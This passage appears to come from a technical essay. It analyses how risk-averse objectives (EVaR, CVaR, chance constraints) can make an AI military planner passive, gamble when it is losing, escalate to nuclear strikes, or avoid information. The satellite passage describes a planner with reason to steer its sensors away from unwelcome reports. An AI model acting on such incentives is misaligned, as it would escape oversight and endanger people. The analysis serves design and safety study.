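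EVaR is extremely cautious in the worked case. At an α of 0.5, HOLD is worth −133 and CONCEDE is worth 10, and the planner holds only if α is above about 0.94. EVaR also loses time consistency, because the best θ depends on when the planner searches for it. With α at 0.95, at the start, a plan to concede if losing is worth 81.3 and a plan to hold is worth 78.7, so the planner plans to concede. At the losing position, a new search values HOLD at 14.8, so the planner holds instead. It could keep to its original plan by using the θ it found at the start throughout.

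Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a gambler who wins 68% of bets and can stop at any time, with a cap of 7 units and a score of −1 for going broke. At an α of 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately, a simple case of passivity, since the odds strongly favour the gambler. Someone with 6 units who bet one at a time would reach 7 about 99.4% of the time, but at this α EVaR weights the 0.6% chance of ruin as if it were about 44%.

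### The breakdown point

When losses can be arbitrarily large, enough risk aversion can make every policy look infinitely bad. *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on the kind of system Whittle studied, calls this "neurotic breakdown". Suppose a normally distributed shock with variance W pushes the system off course by x, causing a loss of ½Px². The probability of a large deviation falls like exp(−x²/2W), while its exponential weight grows like exp(θPx²/2). Once θ reaches 1/(PW), the weight grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so the average weight is infinite. In Vitale's account of the same failure, the penalty on the imagined opponent, Nature, for unlikely shocks becomes too small to stop it from choosing ever larger ones, and the optimisation becomes meaningless.

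Even before that point, extra caution can raise the average cost much more than it reduces variability. In a simulated example from the Stanford slides, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increased the average cost by about 5% and reduced its standard deviation by 8%. Raising θ from 1.25 to 2 added another 15% to the average cost but reduced the standard deviation by only 2%.

Breakdown doesn't require normally distributed shocks. Su and colleagues construct a process with a single situation, a fixed loss at each step and a fixed chance of ending. In the stalemate above, each extra month multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the weight by e^(10θ). The value is −303 at θ = 0.010, −546 at θ = 0.0105, and minus infinity from about θ = 0.01054. With a loss of 30 points a month, breakdown would start at about θ = 0.0035, so even an apparently moderate θ of 0.004 would be too high.

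If the adversary offers terms that are certain to end such a war, a planner past the breakdown point accepts them, however harsh, because any finite loss is better than an infinite one. If no action guarantees an end, every option is equally bad, and the objective gives the planner no reason to prefer restraint to a nuclear strike. The worked case avoids this because no outcome scores below −1000. A developer could set a similar floor on scores in any campaign, but the planner would then again have an incentive to gamble near it.

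## CVaR: judging a plan by its worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces exponential weights with a cut-off. The designer chooses a fraction α, and a plan's value is its average outcome score over the worst fraction α of cases, ignoring the rest. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected score, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible score. CVaR has no breakdown point, because for any α above zero it is finite whenever the plan's average loss is finite.

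Suppose α is 0.05. HOLD's worst 5% of cases are its 0.1% chance of catastrophe and 4.9 percentage points of its chance of defeat, so its CVaR is (0.001 × (−1000) + 0.049 × 0) / 0.05 = −20. ESCALATE has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so its worst 5% of cases are all catastrophes and its CVaR is −1000. CONCEDE is worth 10, more than either, so the planner chooses CONCEDE. The last two columns of the table show the same break-even risks as for entropic risk.

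| α | CONCEDE | HOLD | ESCALATE | HOLD ties with CONCEDE at | Gamble ties with settlement at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | −20 | −1000 | Never | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 10 | −10 | −1000 | Never | 0.45% |
| 0.34 | 10 | 10.3 | −294 | 0.11% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 23 | −200 | 0.75% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35 | −106 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 1 (expected score) | 10 | 39 | −85 | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The planner doesn't escalate at any α, because catastrophe has its own very low score. But it chooses to hold only if α is above about 0.34, and researchers who train for CVaR often use values far below that, between 0.01 and 0.05.

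This passivity comes mainly from the risk of ordinary defeat, which CVaR makes the planner avoid well before it makes the planner careful about nuclear war. Even if HOLD carried no risk of catastrophe, the planner would still concede at any α below about 0.31, because HOLD's one-in-four chance of ordinary defeat fills most of the tail. Yet at an α of 0.34, the planner would accept a 1.5% risk of catastrophe to gamble on victory rather than take a sure settlement. The entropic planner accepted only about 0.14% when it switched to conceding.

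A small α also makes CVaR insensitive to large differences between options. At α = 0.05, raising HOLD's chance of a settlement from 70% to 89.9% leaves its value at −20. And once an option's risk of catastrophe reaches α, further risk doesn't change its score. If restraint carried a 6% risk of catastrophe, an all-out attack carried a 60% risk, and the adversary wouldn't accept surrender, both options would score −1000 and the planner would have no reason to prefer restraint.

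### A threshold for losses

The mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave CVaR a second formula, which is easier to use when a few outcomes carry most of the probability:

CVaR = the maximum over z of z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)].

Here X is the outcome score, z is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The best threshold always lies at the edge of the tail, which for HOLD at an α of 0.05 is 0. Only catastrophe falls short of 0, by 1000 points with probability 0.001, so the average shortfall is 1 and the value is 0 − 1/0.05 = −20. A threshold of 10 would give −60, because defeats would also count as shortfalls.

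If z stays fixed, the planner maximises ordinary expected utility, with a utility function that rises linearly up to z and is flat above it. That function is concave, and a planner that kept using it would be time consistent. But the best z depends on everything that might still happen, so it can change when the planner recalculates mid-campaign.

### Three ways to use CVaR over several decisions

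Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, distinguish three ways of applying CVaR to a sequence of choices. A precommitted planner chooses the policy with the best CVaR at the start and keeps to it. A fixed planner applies the same α at every decision to the outcomes still possible. A nested planner works backwards from the end, taking the CVaR at each stage over the CVaR values of the next stage.

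In the two-stage campaign, the losing position arises 10% of the time, so with α at 0.1 this branch is exactly the worst tenth of cases. The table shows what each planner does.

| Form | CONCEDE if losing | HOLD if losing | ESCALATE if losing | Plan at the start | Action at the losing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 10 | 39 | −85 | HOLD | HOLD |
| Fixed | 10 | 39 | −85 | HOLD | CONCEDE |
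| Nested | 10 | −10 | −1000 | CONCEDE | CONCEDE |

Measured from the start, each policy's CVaR is its average over the losing branch, so the precommitted planner is risk-neutral there and holds. Its threshold in the formula is 100, and no outcome lies above that. The fixed planner makes the same plan, but at the losing position it considers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, values HOLD at −10 and concedes.

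Gagne and Dayan's example has the same structure. At the first choice, an agent can take a sure loss of 4 or go right, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. There it can take 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. At an α of 0.1, the plan to go right and then gamble has a CVaR of (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, while the plan to go right and then take the 0 has a CVaR of 0. But a fixed agent applies the same α again when it reaches the second choice, where the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0. Moghimi and Ku (2025) point out in *Beyond CVaR* that using a fixed α at each step produces a policy that is best by neither the precommitted nor the nested standard.

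The nested form is consistent, but it can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that either action at the second choice has a 10% chance of leading to a further stage, which has a 10% chance of leading to another, where the agent may lose 5. The chance of that loss is 0.001 from the second choice and 0.0001 from the start. Each unlucky step's 10% probability is just enough to fill the tail at that stage, so the nested agent carries the −5 back to the start and takes the sure loss of 4 instead.

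The paper also simulates the three forms on a small grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it quits on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip. With α at 0.18, the nested agent quits immediately. The fixed agent heads for the goal but turns back to quit if it slips. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal even from the bottom row, although an agent that started there with the same α would quit.

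### How past luck changes the planner's caution

A precommitted planner takes more risk after bad luck, as a leader gambling for resurrection does, but for a different reason. CVaR never makes the planner risk-seeking; at most, it becomes risk-neutral. This is harmless if outcomes are scored sensibly, because a risk-neutral planner in the worked case then holds rather than escalates.

When the scores are bad, precommitment can leave a planner without its caution by the time it is losing. This happens in the earlier case where reward clipping scores catastrophe the same as defeat and the adversary has ruled out a settlement. At the losing position, a fixed planner with α at 0.1 values HOLD and ESCALATE at 0, so it concedes on the present terms. The precommitted planner escalates because it averages over the whole branch, which gives 15 for ESCALATE, 10 for CONCEDE and 5 for HOLD.

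The precommitted planner's behaviour also depends on how likely defeat looked before the war. If the forecast had given the losing position a 50% chance instead of 10%, the worst tenth of all cases would be the worst fifth of that branch. HOLD would then be worth −5, and the planner would concede. Two planners with the same α, adversary and three options could therefore act differently because their prewar forecasts differed.

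Good luck has the opposite effect. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) simulated agents that cross a grid with a lava pit along the bottom row. The precommitted agent takes a fairly risky route at first and keeps further from the pit later. They call this an inverted house-money effect, after gamblers who take more risks with their winnings. In another example, an agent has a 5% chance of dying at each step. If it begins with an α of 0.3, its effective α falls to 0.26 after one safe step and to 0.22 after two.

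The nested planner ignores past luck, but its caution depends on how finely the designer divides up time. In another example, each stage gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. Over four stages, the precommitted value at an α of 0.1 is about 0.88, because the gains usually outweigh the losses. The nested value is −4, because the calculation counts every stage as a loss, so each added stage lowers the value by 1 even though the stage is favourable on average.

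Nesting also magnifies a constant danger. If a step has a probability h of ending in death, and h is less than α, the nested agent acts as if the probability were h/α. At an α of 0.1, it treats a 5% hazard as 50%. If a war carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month and nothing else were uncertain, the risk over a year would be about 1.2%, but a nested planner with that α would act as if it were 11%. If each week brought its own chance of a setback, a developer who switched the simulation from monthly to weekly decisions could make the planner much more passive without changing α.

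### Computing a precommitted policy

A precommitted planner has to remember something about the past to know how cautious to be. It can remember the threshold z and keep a running total of the points won and lost so far. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the best policy then needs no other information about the past and no randomisation. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a program that solves the problem for many starting budgets, chooses the budget with the highest CVaR and updates it after every reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also adds a running quantity to the planner's state. Keeping a running total makes the computation harder because the total can take a huge range of values.

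The alternative uses the dual form of CVaR, which is the lowest expected score that an imagined opponent can cause by multiplying probabilities by at most 1/α. For HOLD at α = 0.05, the opponent multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 20, to 2%, and puts the other 98% on defeat, which gives −20 again. In a campaign, the planner can track its current risk level by multiplying α by the factor the opponent applied to the branch the planner has entered. In the two-stage case, the opponent multiplies the losing branch by 10, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1. This shortcut looked attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1 and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every α.

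Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the shortcut can return an inferior policy, however finely the program divides the range of levels. The shortcut correctly evaluates a policy that doesn't depend on the level, but it can fail when choosing between policies. Methods that track the running total don't have this flaw.

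The shortcut fails in a variation on the worked case, where α is 0.5 and the war has a 50% chance of reaching the losing position and otherwise ends in a truce worth 30. Judged from the start, holding if losing has a CVaR of 21.5 and conceding has a CVaR of 10. In the shortcut, the opponent first divides the tail between the two branches, and the planner then chooses the best action for the level it receives. The opponent gives the losing position a level of 0.3375, at which HOLD and CONCEDE are both worth 10, so the total is 0.3375 × 10 + 0.6625 × 30 = 23.25. No real policy has a CVaR that high, because an opponent facing a fixed policy could divide the tail differently. Because the two actions tie, the program may also return CONCEDE.

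*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the error more generally. It proves that the shortcut never values a policy below its true CVaR, so any mistake makes a plan look safer than it is. In the counterexample from Hau and colleagues, the program reaches one situation with a level of 0.5 and picks an action suited to that level. But given that action, the situation accounts for the entire worst half of cases, so its level should have been 1. At that level, the program would have picked a different action.

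They then show that no refinement of the calculation can produce one policy for every α. In the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that situation, but the best policy for each starting level takes a different action there. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion. A planner built on the shortcut therefore shouldn't let officials change α during a crisis.

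### Spectral risk measures

Much of CVaR's passivity comes from ignoring outcomes outside the tail. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α, so it can include all outcomes while giving the worst ones more weight. The simplest version combines the expected score with one CVaR.

Suppose the planner puts 60% of the weight on the expected score and 40% on CVaR at an α of 0.05. HOLD is then worth 0.6 × 39 + 0.4 × (−20) = 15.4, CONCEDE 10 and ESCALATE −451, so the planner holds. It would prefer a gamble between victory and catastrophe to a sure settlement only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 0.53%, compared with 1.5% for plain CVaR at an α of 0.34. The mixture therefore separates aversion to catastrophe from aversion to defeat better than plain CVaR does. The planner is still easy to threaten, because HOLD ties with CONCEDE once HOLD's catastrophe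 risk rises from 0.1% to 0.16%.

Moghimi and Ku's learning algorithm for these measures tracks the running total. They use the dual form only to explain how a finished policy's risk aversion changes over time. In one example, the starting measure puts 70% of its weight on CVaR at 0.4 and 30% on CVaR at 0.8. After an unlucky first step, the levels rise to 0.5 and about 0.87, and after a lucky one they fall to 0.25 and 0.7. A planner that optimizes a spectral measure therefore becomes bolder after bad luck, as the precommitted planner does.

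Giving some weight to the average score may even improve the worst cases. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in wind. Agents trained only on CVaR at 0.2 had an average CVaR of −13.5, while agents trained on an equal mixture of CVaR and expected score averaged −2.9. This is weak evidence because results varied widely between training runs. In a simulated trading task, the agents trained only on CVaR did better in the worst cases. Still, there is good reason to expect the effect in some tasks, because learning only from bad outcomes can prevent an agent from discovering good strategies.

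### Learning only from the worst runs

The usual way to train for CVaR is to simulate a batch of runs, keep only the worst fraction α, and adjust the policy to make those runs less likely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identifies two problems with this method. It wastes 95% of the data when α is 0.05, and it causes "blindness to success", meaning that the policy never learns from runs that go well.

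Training can also stall completely. Each remaining run affects the policy in proportion to how far its score falls below the edge of the tail. If all the runs in the tail have the same score, none of them has any effect. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share β of runs is stuck at the same worst score, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²),

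where N is the number of runs in a batch. With 400 runs, an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.25, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

The paper's example is a maze in which the shortest path to the goal passes a guard post. The guard is there 20% of the time, and meeting the guard loses the agent an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The longer path that avoids the post has the best CVaR. During standard training at an α of 0.05, the agent took the longer path in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent had wandered in all of the worst runs without meeting the guard or finding the goal. Those runs all scored −32, and because their scores were identical, the agent learned nothing from them.

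The same thing could happen to a planner that already escalates. Suppose a developer trains a planner to win, so that it nearly always chooses ESCALATE at the losing position, and then retrains it there for CVaR at α = 0.05. In a batch of 400 runs, about 40 end in catastrophe. The worst 20 all score −1000, so the retraining has almost no effect. This retraining may never stop the planner from escalating, even though CVaR ranks ESCALATE last.

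Greenberg and colleagues' solution starts with α at 1 and lowers it gradually, while a separate program makes difficult conditions more common in the simulation. In the maze, the agent needed both parts to learn the long path. It learned the short path when α was lowered gradually without the harder conditions, and it remained blind to success with the harder conditions alone. In a driving task, the full method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other methods tested. The method requires a simulator whose conditions the developer can control, and for a nuclear crisis someone would have to decide which conditions are dangerous.

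Later methods make more use of the discarded runs. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second term to the objective so that the policy can learn from all the data. In *Return Capping* (2025), Mead, Costen and colleagues keep every run but lower any score above a cap to the cap. They prove that the policy with the best average capped score also has the best CVaR, as long as the cap equals the score at the edge of the best policy's tail. This cap is the threshold z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

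Mead and colleagues also found that the standard method can make an agent passive when the objective doesn't call for it. In a game of six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning, the policy with the best CVaR at an α of 0.2 places bets, but standard training produced an agent that bet nothing. In a harder version of the guarded maze, agents trained with capping found the best path in all six training runs. Agents trained with the standard method never reached the goal, and those trained with a stronger variant of it found the best path twice. But the results depended heavily on the minimum cap, and in the maze a value well below the theoretically correct one worked better.

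Capping would give the escalating planner strong evidence against escalation in every batch. At an α of 0.05, the correct cap in the worked case is 10, the value of CONCEDE, and the average capped scores are 10 for CONCEDE, 6.5 for HOLD and −98.5 for ESCALATE. The planner would still learn to concede, because with that cap a settlement scores no higher than the adversary's present terms.

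## Chance constraints: a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

Concave utility, entropic risk and CVaR all deal with catastrophe through its outcome score. A chance constraint deals with it separately, as a limit that the planner may not exceed whatever it would gain. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced the method for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Added to the success-probability objective, it gives the problem

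maximise P(victory) subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ δ.

With δ at 1%, the limit excludes ESCALATE, which has a 10% risk of catastrophe. The planner then chooses HOLD over CONCEDE because HOLD has a 5% chance of victory and CONCEDE has none. It makes the same choice at any δ from 0.1% to just under 10%. Below 0.1%, the limit allows only CONCEDE.

This solves the earlier problem of keeping the tolerated risk small without making surrender as attractive as HOLD. The planner still chooses HOLD even when the limit is 0.2%.

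Within the limit, though, the planner still maximises only its chance of victory. Suppose it could order a raid with a 5.1% chance of victory, a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and no chance of a settlement. With δ at 1%, the planner would choose the raid, even though the raid's expected score is −3.9 and HOLD's is 39. Maximising a graded score under the same limit avoids this. If catastrophe is scored 0, like defeat, because the limit already covers it, HOLD's expected score is 40 and the raid's is 5.1.

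### Spending the whole allowance

A planner that is allowed to randomise can do slightly better than HOLD. If it escalates with probability p and holds otherwise, its risk of catastrophe is 0.1% + 9.9% × p. Setting this equal to the 1% ceiling gives p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The planner's chance of victory then rises from 5% to 5.9%.

Each extra percentage point of permitted catastrophe probability raises the probability of victory by about one percentage point, so the planner takes on more risk until it reaches the limit. With δ = 1%, it will therefore run the full 1% risk rather than avoid nuclear risk where it can.

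Even if a developer forbids randomisation, chance events in the campaign have the same effect. In the two-stage case, the planner reaches the losing position 10% of the time, and escalating there leads to catastrophe 10% of the time. If the planner always escalates there, its risk of catastrophe from the start is exactly 1%, which satisfies the limit. This policy also has the best chance of victory, 91.5%, so the planner adopts it, even though the limit was meant to prevent that gamble.

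| Limit δ | Choice at the losing position | How often it escalates there if it may randomise | Plan made at the start | How often that plan escalates when losing if it may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | CONCEDE | 0% | HOLD | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | HOLD | 0% | HOLD | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | HOLD | 4.0% | HOLD | 49.5% |
| 1% | HOLD | 9.1% | ESCALATE | 100% |

A limit that applies only at the start must be tightened to 0.01%, the risk of holding, to stop a randomising planner from ever escalating. The right limit also depends on the prewar forecast. If the chance of reaching the losing position were 5%, a 1% limit would permit a gamble there with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A stronger military position before the war therefore lets the planner take greater risks if it starts losing.

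### Stochastic self-destruction

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same pattern in robotics. They study planners that can't observe their situation directly and instead keep a belief, a set of probabilities about what it might be. Their limit applies to expected cost, which equals the probability of catastrophe if catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

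In their example, a rover has to get past a cave without exceeding an expected cost of 5. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the tunnel with the higher reward has a 50% chance of being rocky. On the way, the rover observes the terrain imperfectly. The expected cost of continuing is 8 if the observation suggests rocks and 2 if it suggests clear ground. The average is 5, so the best policy under the limit is to continue in both cases, for a reward of 12. In half of all runs, the rover therefore drives on after learning that its expected cost is over the limit, even though a lower-cost action is available.

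Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction. In the overall probability of catastrophe, the clear runs offset the risk taken in the rocky ones, just as the 90% of campaigns that go well offset escalation in the rest. Ho and colleagues stress that the fault lies in the problem, not in the algorithms that solve it, and that forbidding randomisation doesn't remove the fault.

A rover that replans at every step will turn back after seeing rocks, but it set out because it expected to continue. In the simulations, replanning reduced its average reward from 12 to about 6, while a different route chosen at the start would have earned 10 at a cost of exactly 5. In the two-stage war, a planner might likewise turn down a good prewar compromise because it expects to gamble if it is losing, and then find, once it is losing, that the limit forbids the gamble.

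### A limit that holds after every history

The repair is to impose the limit again at every point the planner can reach. Without discounting, the rule of Ho and colleagues is

expected cost of the actions taken so far + expected cost of the rest of the plan ≤ the limit,

for every possible history of actions and observations. At the losing position, the 90% of campaigns that went well no longer count, so ESCALATE's 10% breaks a 1% limit and the planner holds. They prove that some best policy under this rule never randomises. A coin flip can't hide a forbidden action, because the history in which the coin selects that action has to satisfy the limit too.

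In the two-stage case, the repair lowers the probability of victory by one percentage point, from 91.5% to 90.5%. The table shows how much it reduced performance in some of Ho and colleagues' simulations. RockSample is a standard test in which a rover decides which rocks are worth visiting.

| Task | Reward, limit at the start only | Runs that broke the repaired limit | Reward with replanning at every step | Reward, limit after every history |
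|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 6.61 |

The repaired planner never broke the limit. It lost between 2% and nearly 40% of the reward, though some of that loss may come from the new algorithm, which searches large problems more slowly. On the 4-rock task, the planner matched the older methods when the limit was too loose to matter, so the loss there probably comes from the rule rather than the algorithm.

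Ho and colleagues count each action's expected cost against the allowance when the planner takes it, so HOLD uses 0.1 percentage points whether or not a catastrophe follows. If a developer instead counted a full cost of 1 when a catastrophe happened, a history containing one would exceed any limit below 100%, and the rule would allow only CONCEDE.

Risk also accumulates over a long war. If each month of holding carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a 1% limit is reached after ten months. In the eleventh, the planner must accept the adversary's terms, even though the war is no more dangerous than it was in the first. Setting a new 1% limit every month would avoid this, but the planner could then take a 1% risk each month, each time planning to stop afterwards, and the total risk over a year would be about 11%.

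Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, also object that an ordinary chance constraint averages over what the planner may later observe. They note that an earlier algorithm, RAO*, partly fixes this by enforcing the constraint from each later belief. Their own rule sets how safe the planner's beliefs must remain and the share of futures, ε, in which they may fall short of that level. No future is exempt when ε is zero, but if ε is 10%, the exempt futures could be exactly the tenth of campaigns in which the planner is losing, and the original failure would return.

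### When no option meets the limit

A limit gives the planner no guidance if every option breaks it. Suppose the adversary withdraws its terms, so that conceding is impossible, and puts its missiles on alert, which raises HOLD's risk to 2%. With δ at 1%, neither HOLD nor ESCALATE is admissible, and the planner's action depends on a fallback rule that the designers may hardly have thought about.

The program escalates if it drops the limit and maximises the chance of victory, but holds if it picks the action with the lowest risk. Many programs replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. Here, HOLD exceeds the limit by 1 percentage point and ESCALATE by 9, so the program escalates if the penalty per excess point is equivalent to less than a 1.25-point drop in the chance of victory.

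Published algorithms handle this case differently, and some don't specify what to do. Ho and colleagues fall back on the action with the lowest expected cost. When they reimplemented an older algorithm for comparison, they found no instructions for this case and had to add the same rule. A newer method, in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), returns UNRESOLVED and no policy. An army keeps acting even without new orders, so someone has to decide in advance what it will do when the planner returns no policy.

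Choosing the lowest-risk action as a fallback can lead to a first strike. If the planner believed that the adversary was about to launch and put HOLD's risk at 12%, it would choose ESCALATE, whose risk is 10%. Payne's first-strike scenario put models in a very similar position. A ban on nuclear first use would still apply in that situation.

### When information does harm

A planner under a chance constraint may do better by its own standard if it knows less. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which free information has negative value and perfect information is worse than a sample.

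The worked case can show the same pattern. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adversary's missiles are on alert. If they are, HOLD carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise it carries none, so the average risk is still 0.1%. HOLD's chance of victory is 5% either way. With a 1% limit and no further information, the planner always holds. If it receives an accurate satellite report, it has to concede whenever the missiles are on alert, which lowers its chance of victory to 4.75%. A satellite that detects only half of the alerts and never raises a false alarm does less harm, lowering the chance to 4.875%.

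The accurate report lowers the expected score from 39 to 38.5, even though it removes the risk of catastrophe. This is because holding during an alert is worth 20 points on the full outcome scores, while conceding is worth only 10. A planner that controlled its own satellites would therefore have a reason to point them elsewhere to avoid receiving the report.

An expected-utility planner never has this reason to avoid information, because it can always ignore a report. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the same point about cautious decision-makers who can't settle on one set of probabilities: free information can hurt them only if they have to act on it. A limit that is reapplied after each report forces the planner to act on the report, because bad news makes its old choice inadmissible.

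The designer must choose between two problems. If the limit applies only at the start, the planner can carry on after reading any report, so information can't hurt it, but it may gamble when losing. Applying the limit after every history prevents the gamble, but then information can hurt the planner. The rover example contains both problems. A rover that couldn't observe the rocks could drive through at an expected cost of 5 and earn 12. Because this rover will observe them, the repaired rule makes it take the other route and earn 10.

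Blau's example started an argument that lasted until 1987. Charnes and Cooper disputed it in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. Hogan, Morris and Thompson broadened the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared chance constraints with models that penalize corrections to a plan once the facts are known, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied, in their *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, that the critics' simple example contained an error. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called that issue tangential to their conclusions.

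In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by treating the problem as one of maximising a utility function. LaValle objected in a 1987 response that the utility problem isn't equivalent to the constrained one, so the absence of the anomaly in the utility problem doesn't refute Blau. Jagannathan offered a counterexample to LaValle's argument in *Response*. Nau then reviewed the dispute in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

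LaValle's objection seems the most relevant to a planner. A utility function can prevent information from being harmful, but only by giving up the fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, which was the reason for using a chance constraint.

### Disasters beyond the limit

A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe doesn't limit how bad the catastrophe is. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how this affects an investor who maximises expected utility but must have at most an α probability of ending below some floor, such as 90% of starting wealth.

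The investor's best plan divides the possible futures into three groups. In good futures, the investor behaves much as it would without the limit. In moderately bad ones, it insures itself so that its wealth ends at the floor. In the worst ones, which have a total probability of exactly α, it has no insurance because they are the most expensive to insure against. Paying for insurance against the moderately bad futures leaves it with less wealth in the worst ones, so its large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit.

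The limit also changes how much risk the investor takes along the way. Basak and Shapiro explain that when markets have fallen and it is unclear whether the investor will end above the floor, the investor holds more stocks than an unconstrained investor would, because a recovery could still lift their wealth to the floor. If markets fall much further, the investor returns to their normal holdings. The extra risk-taking resembles gambling for resurrection but is milder, and it is caused by a rule meant to control risk.

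The result depends on how markets move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that adding a risk of sudden price jumps pushes the investor towards insuring everything and makes the problem less severe. But the basic weakness doesn't depend on markets. Suppose two escalation plans each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one risks a limited nuclear exchange and the other the destruction of every large city on both sides. A planner with a 1% limit treats them as equally safe, and picks the second if it offers a slightly better chance of victory.

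Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected size of losses below the floor instead of their probability. Their investor then loses less in the worst futures than with no limit. A planner could similarly cap its expected loss from catastrophes at, say, 10 points. That would permit a 1% chance of an outcome scored at −1000, but only a 0.033% chance of one scored at −30,000. The designers would again have to score each catastrophe, which a plain chance constraint doesn't require.

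### Estimating a small probability

The limit applies to the planner's estimate of the risk, and small risks are hard to estimate. If a policy causes no catastrophe in n simulated campaigns, we can be 95% confident that its risk in the simulator is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is under 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a catastrophe, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. Payne's tournament had 21 games, and that many without a catastrophe would only show that the risk is below about 13%.

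More runs reduce only the statistical error. Errors in the simulator's assumptions can be much larger, and we have no record of nuclear exchanges between nuclear powers to check those assumptions against. For example, the accident rate in Payne's games was simply a rule of the simulation, and a planner with a 1% limit would have behaved quite differently if the rate had been 0.5%.

Optimisation makes these errors worse, because the planner looks for the plan with the best chance of victory among those that appear to meet the limit, and some of those plans appear safe only by luck. Suppose it considers 20 escalation plans, each with a true risk of 3%, and tests each in 100 simulated runs. A plan passes a 1% limit if it causes at most one catastrophe, which happens about 19% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 99%. If that plan also has a better chance of victory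 than HOLD, the planner chooses it. Examining more plans makes the planner more likely to find one whose risk it has underestimated.

Errors in the simulator cause the same problem, but new runs won't expose them. If the simulator omits one way a crisis can escalate, plans that depend on the omission look both safe and effective. New runs do expose plans that only looked safe by luck. In 1,000 new runs, a plan with a 3% risk would cause about 30 catastrophes, while the limit allows 10.

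### Learning a policy under a certified limit

Lu and Yi designed their learning method with this selection problem in mind. The planner starts with a safety budget, and each action uses some of it. The limit applies to the probability of overspending. From samples of what each action leads to, the method builds a table of q(s, b, h), an upper bound on the probability of overspending from situation s with budget b left at step h. It works backwards from the end:

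q(s, b, h) = the maximum over plausible p of Σ p(s′) q(s′, b − cost, h + 1).

Here p is a set of probabilities for the next situation s′, and it is plausible if it is close enough to the sampled frequencies. At the end, q is 1 if the planner has overspent and 0 otherwise. The method also rounds costs up and the starting budget down, so its errors tend to make the planner more cautious.

With high probability, the bound holds for all the policies under consideration at once, so it remains valid for whichever one the optimiser picks, no matter how many it evaluates. The method is guaranteed to give an answer only if some policy's risk is below the limit by a margin ρ, and halving ρ roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to certify safety. Lu and Yi prove that no method of this kind can avoid that growth in the worst case.

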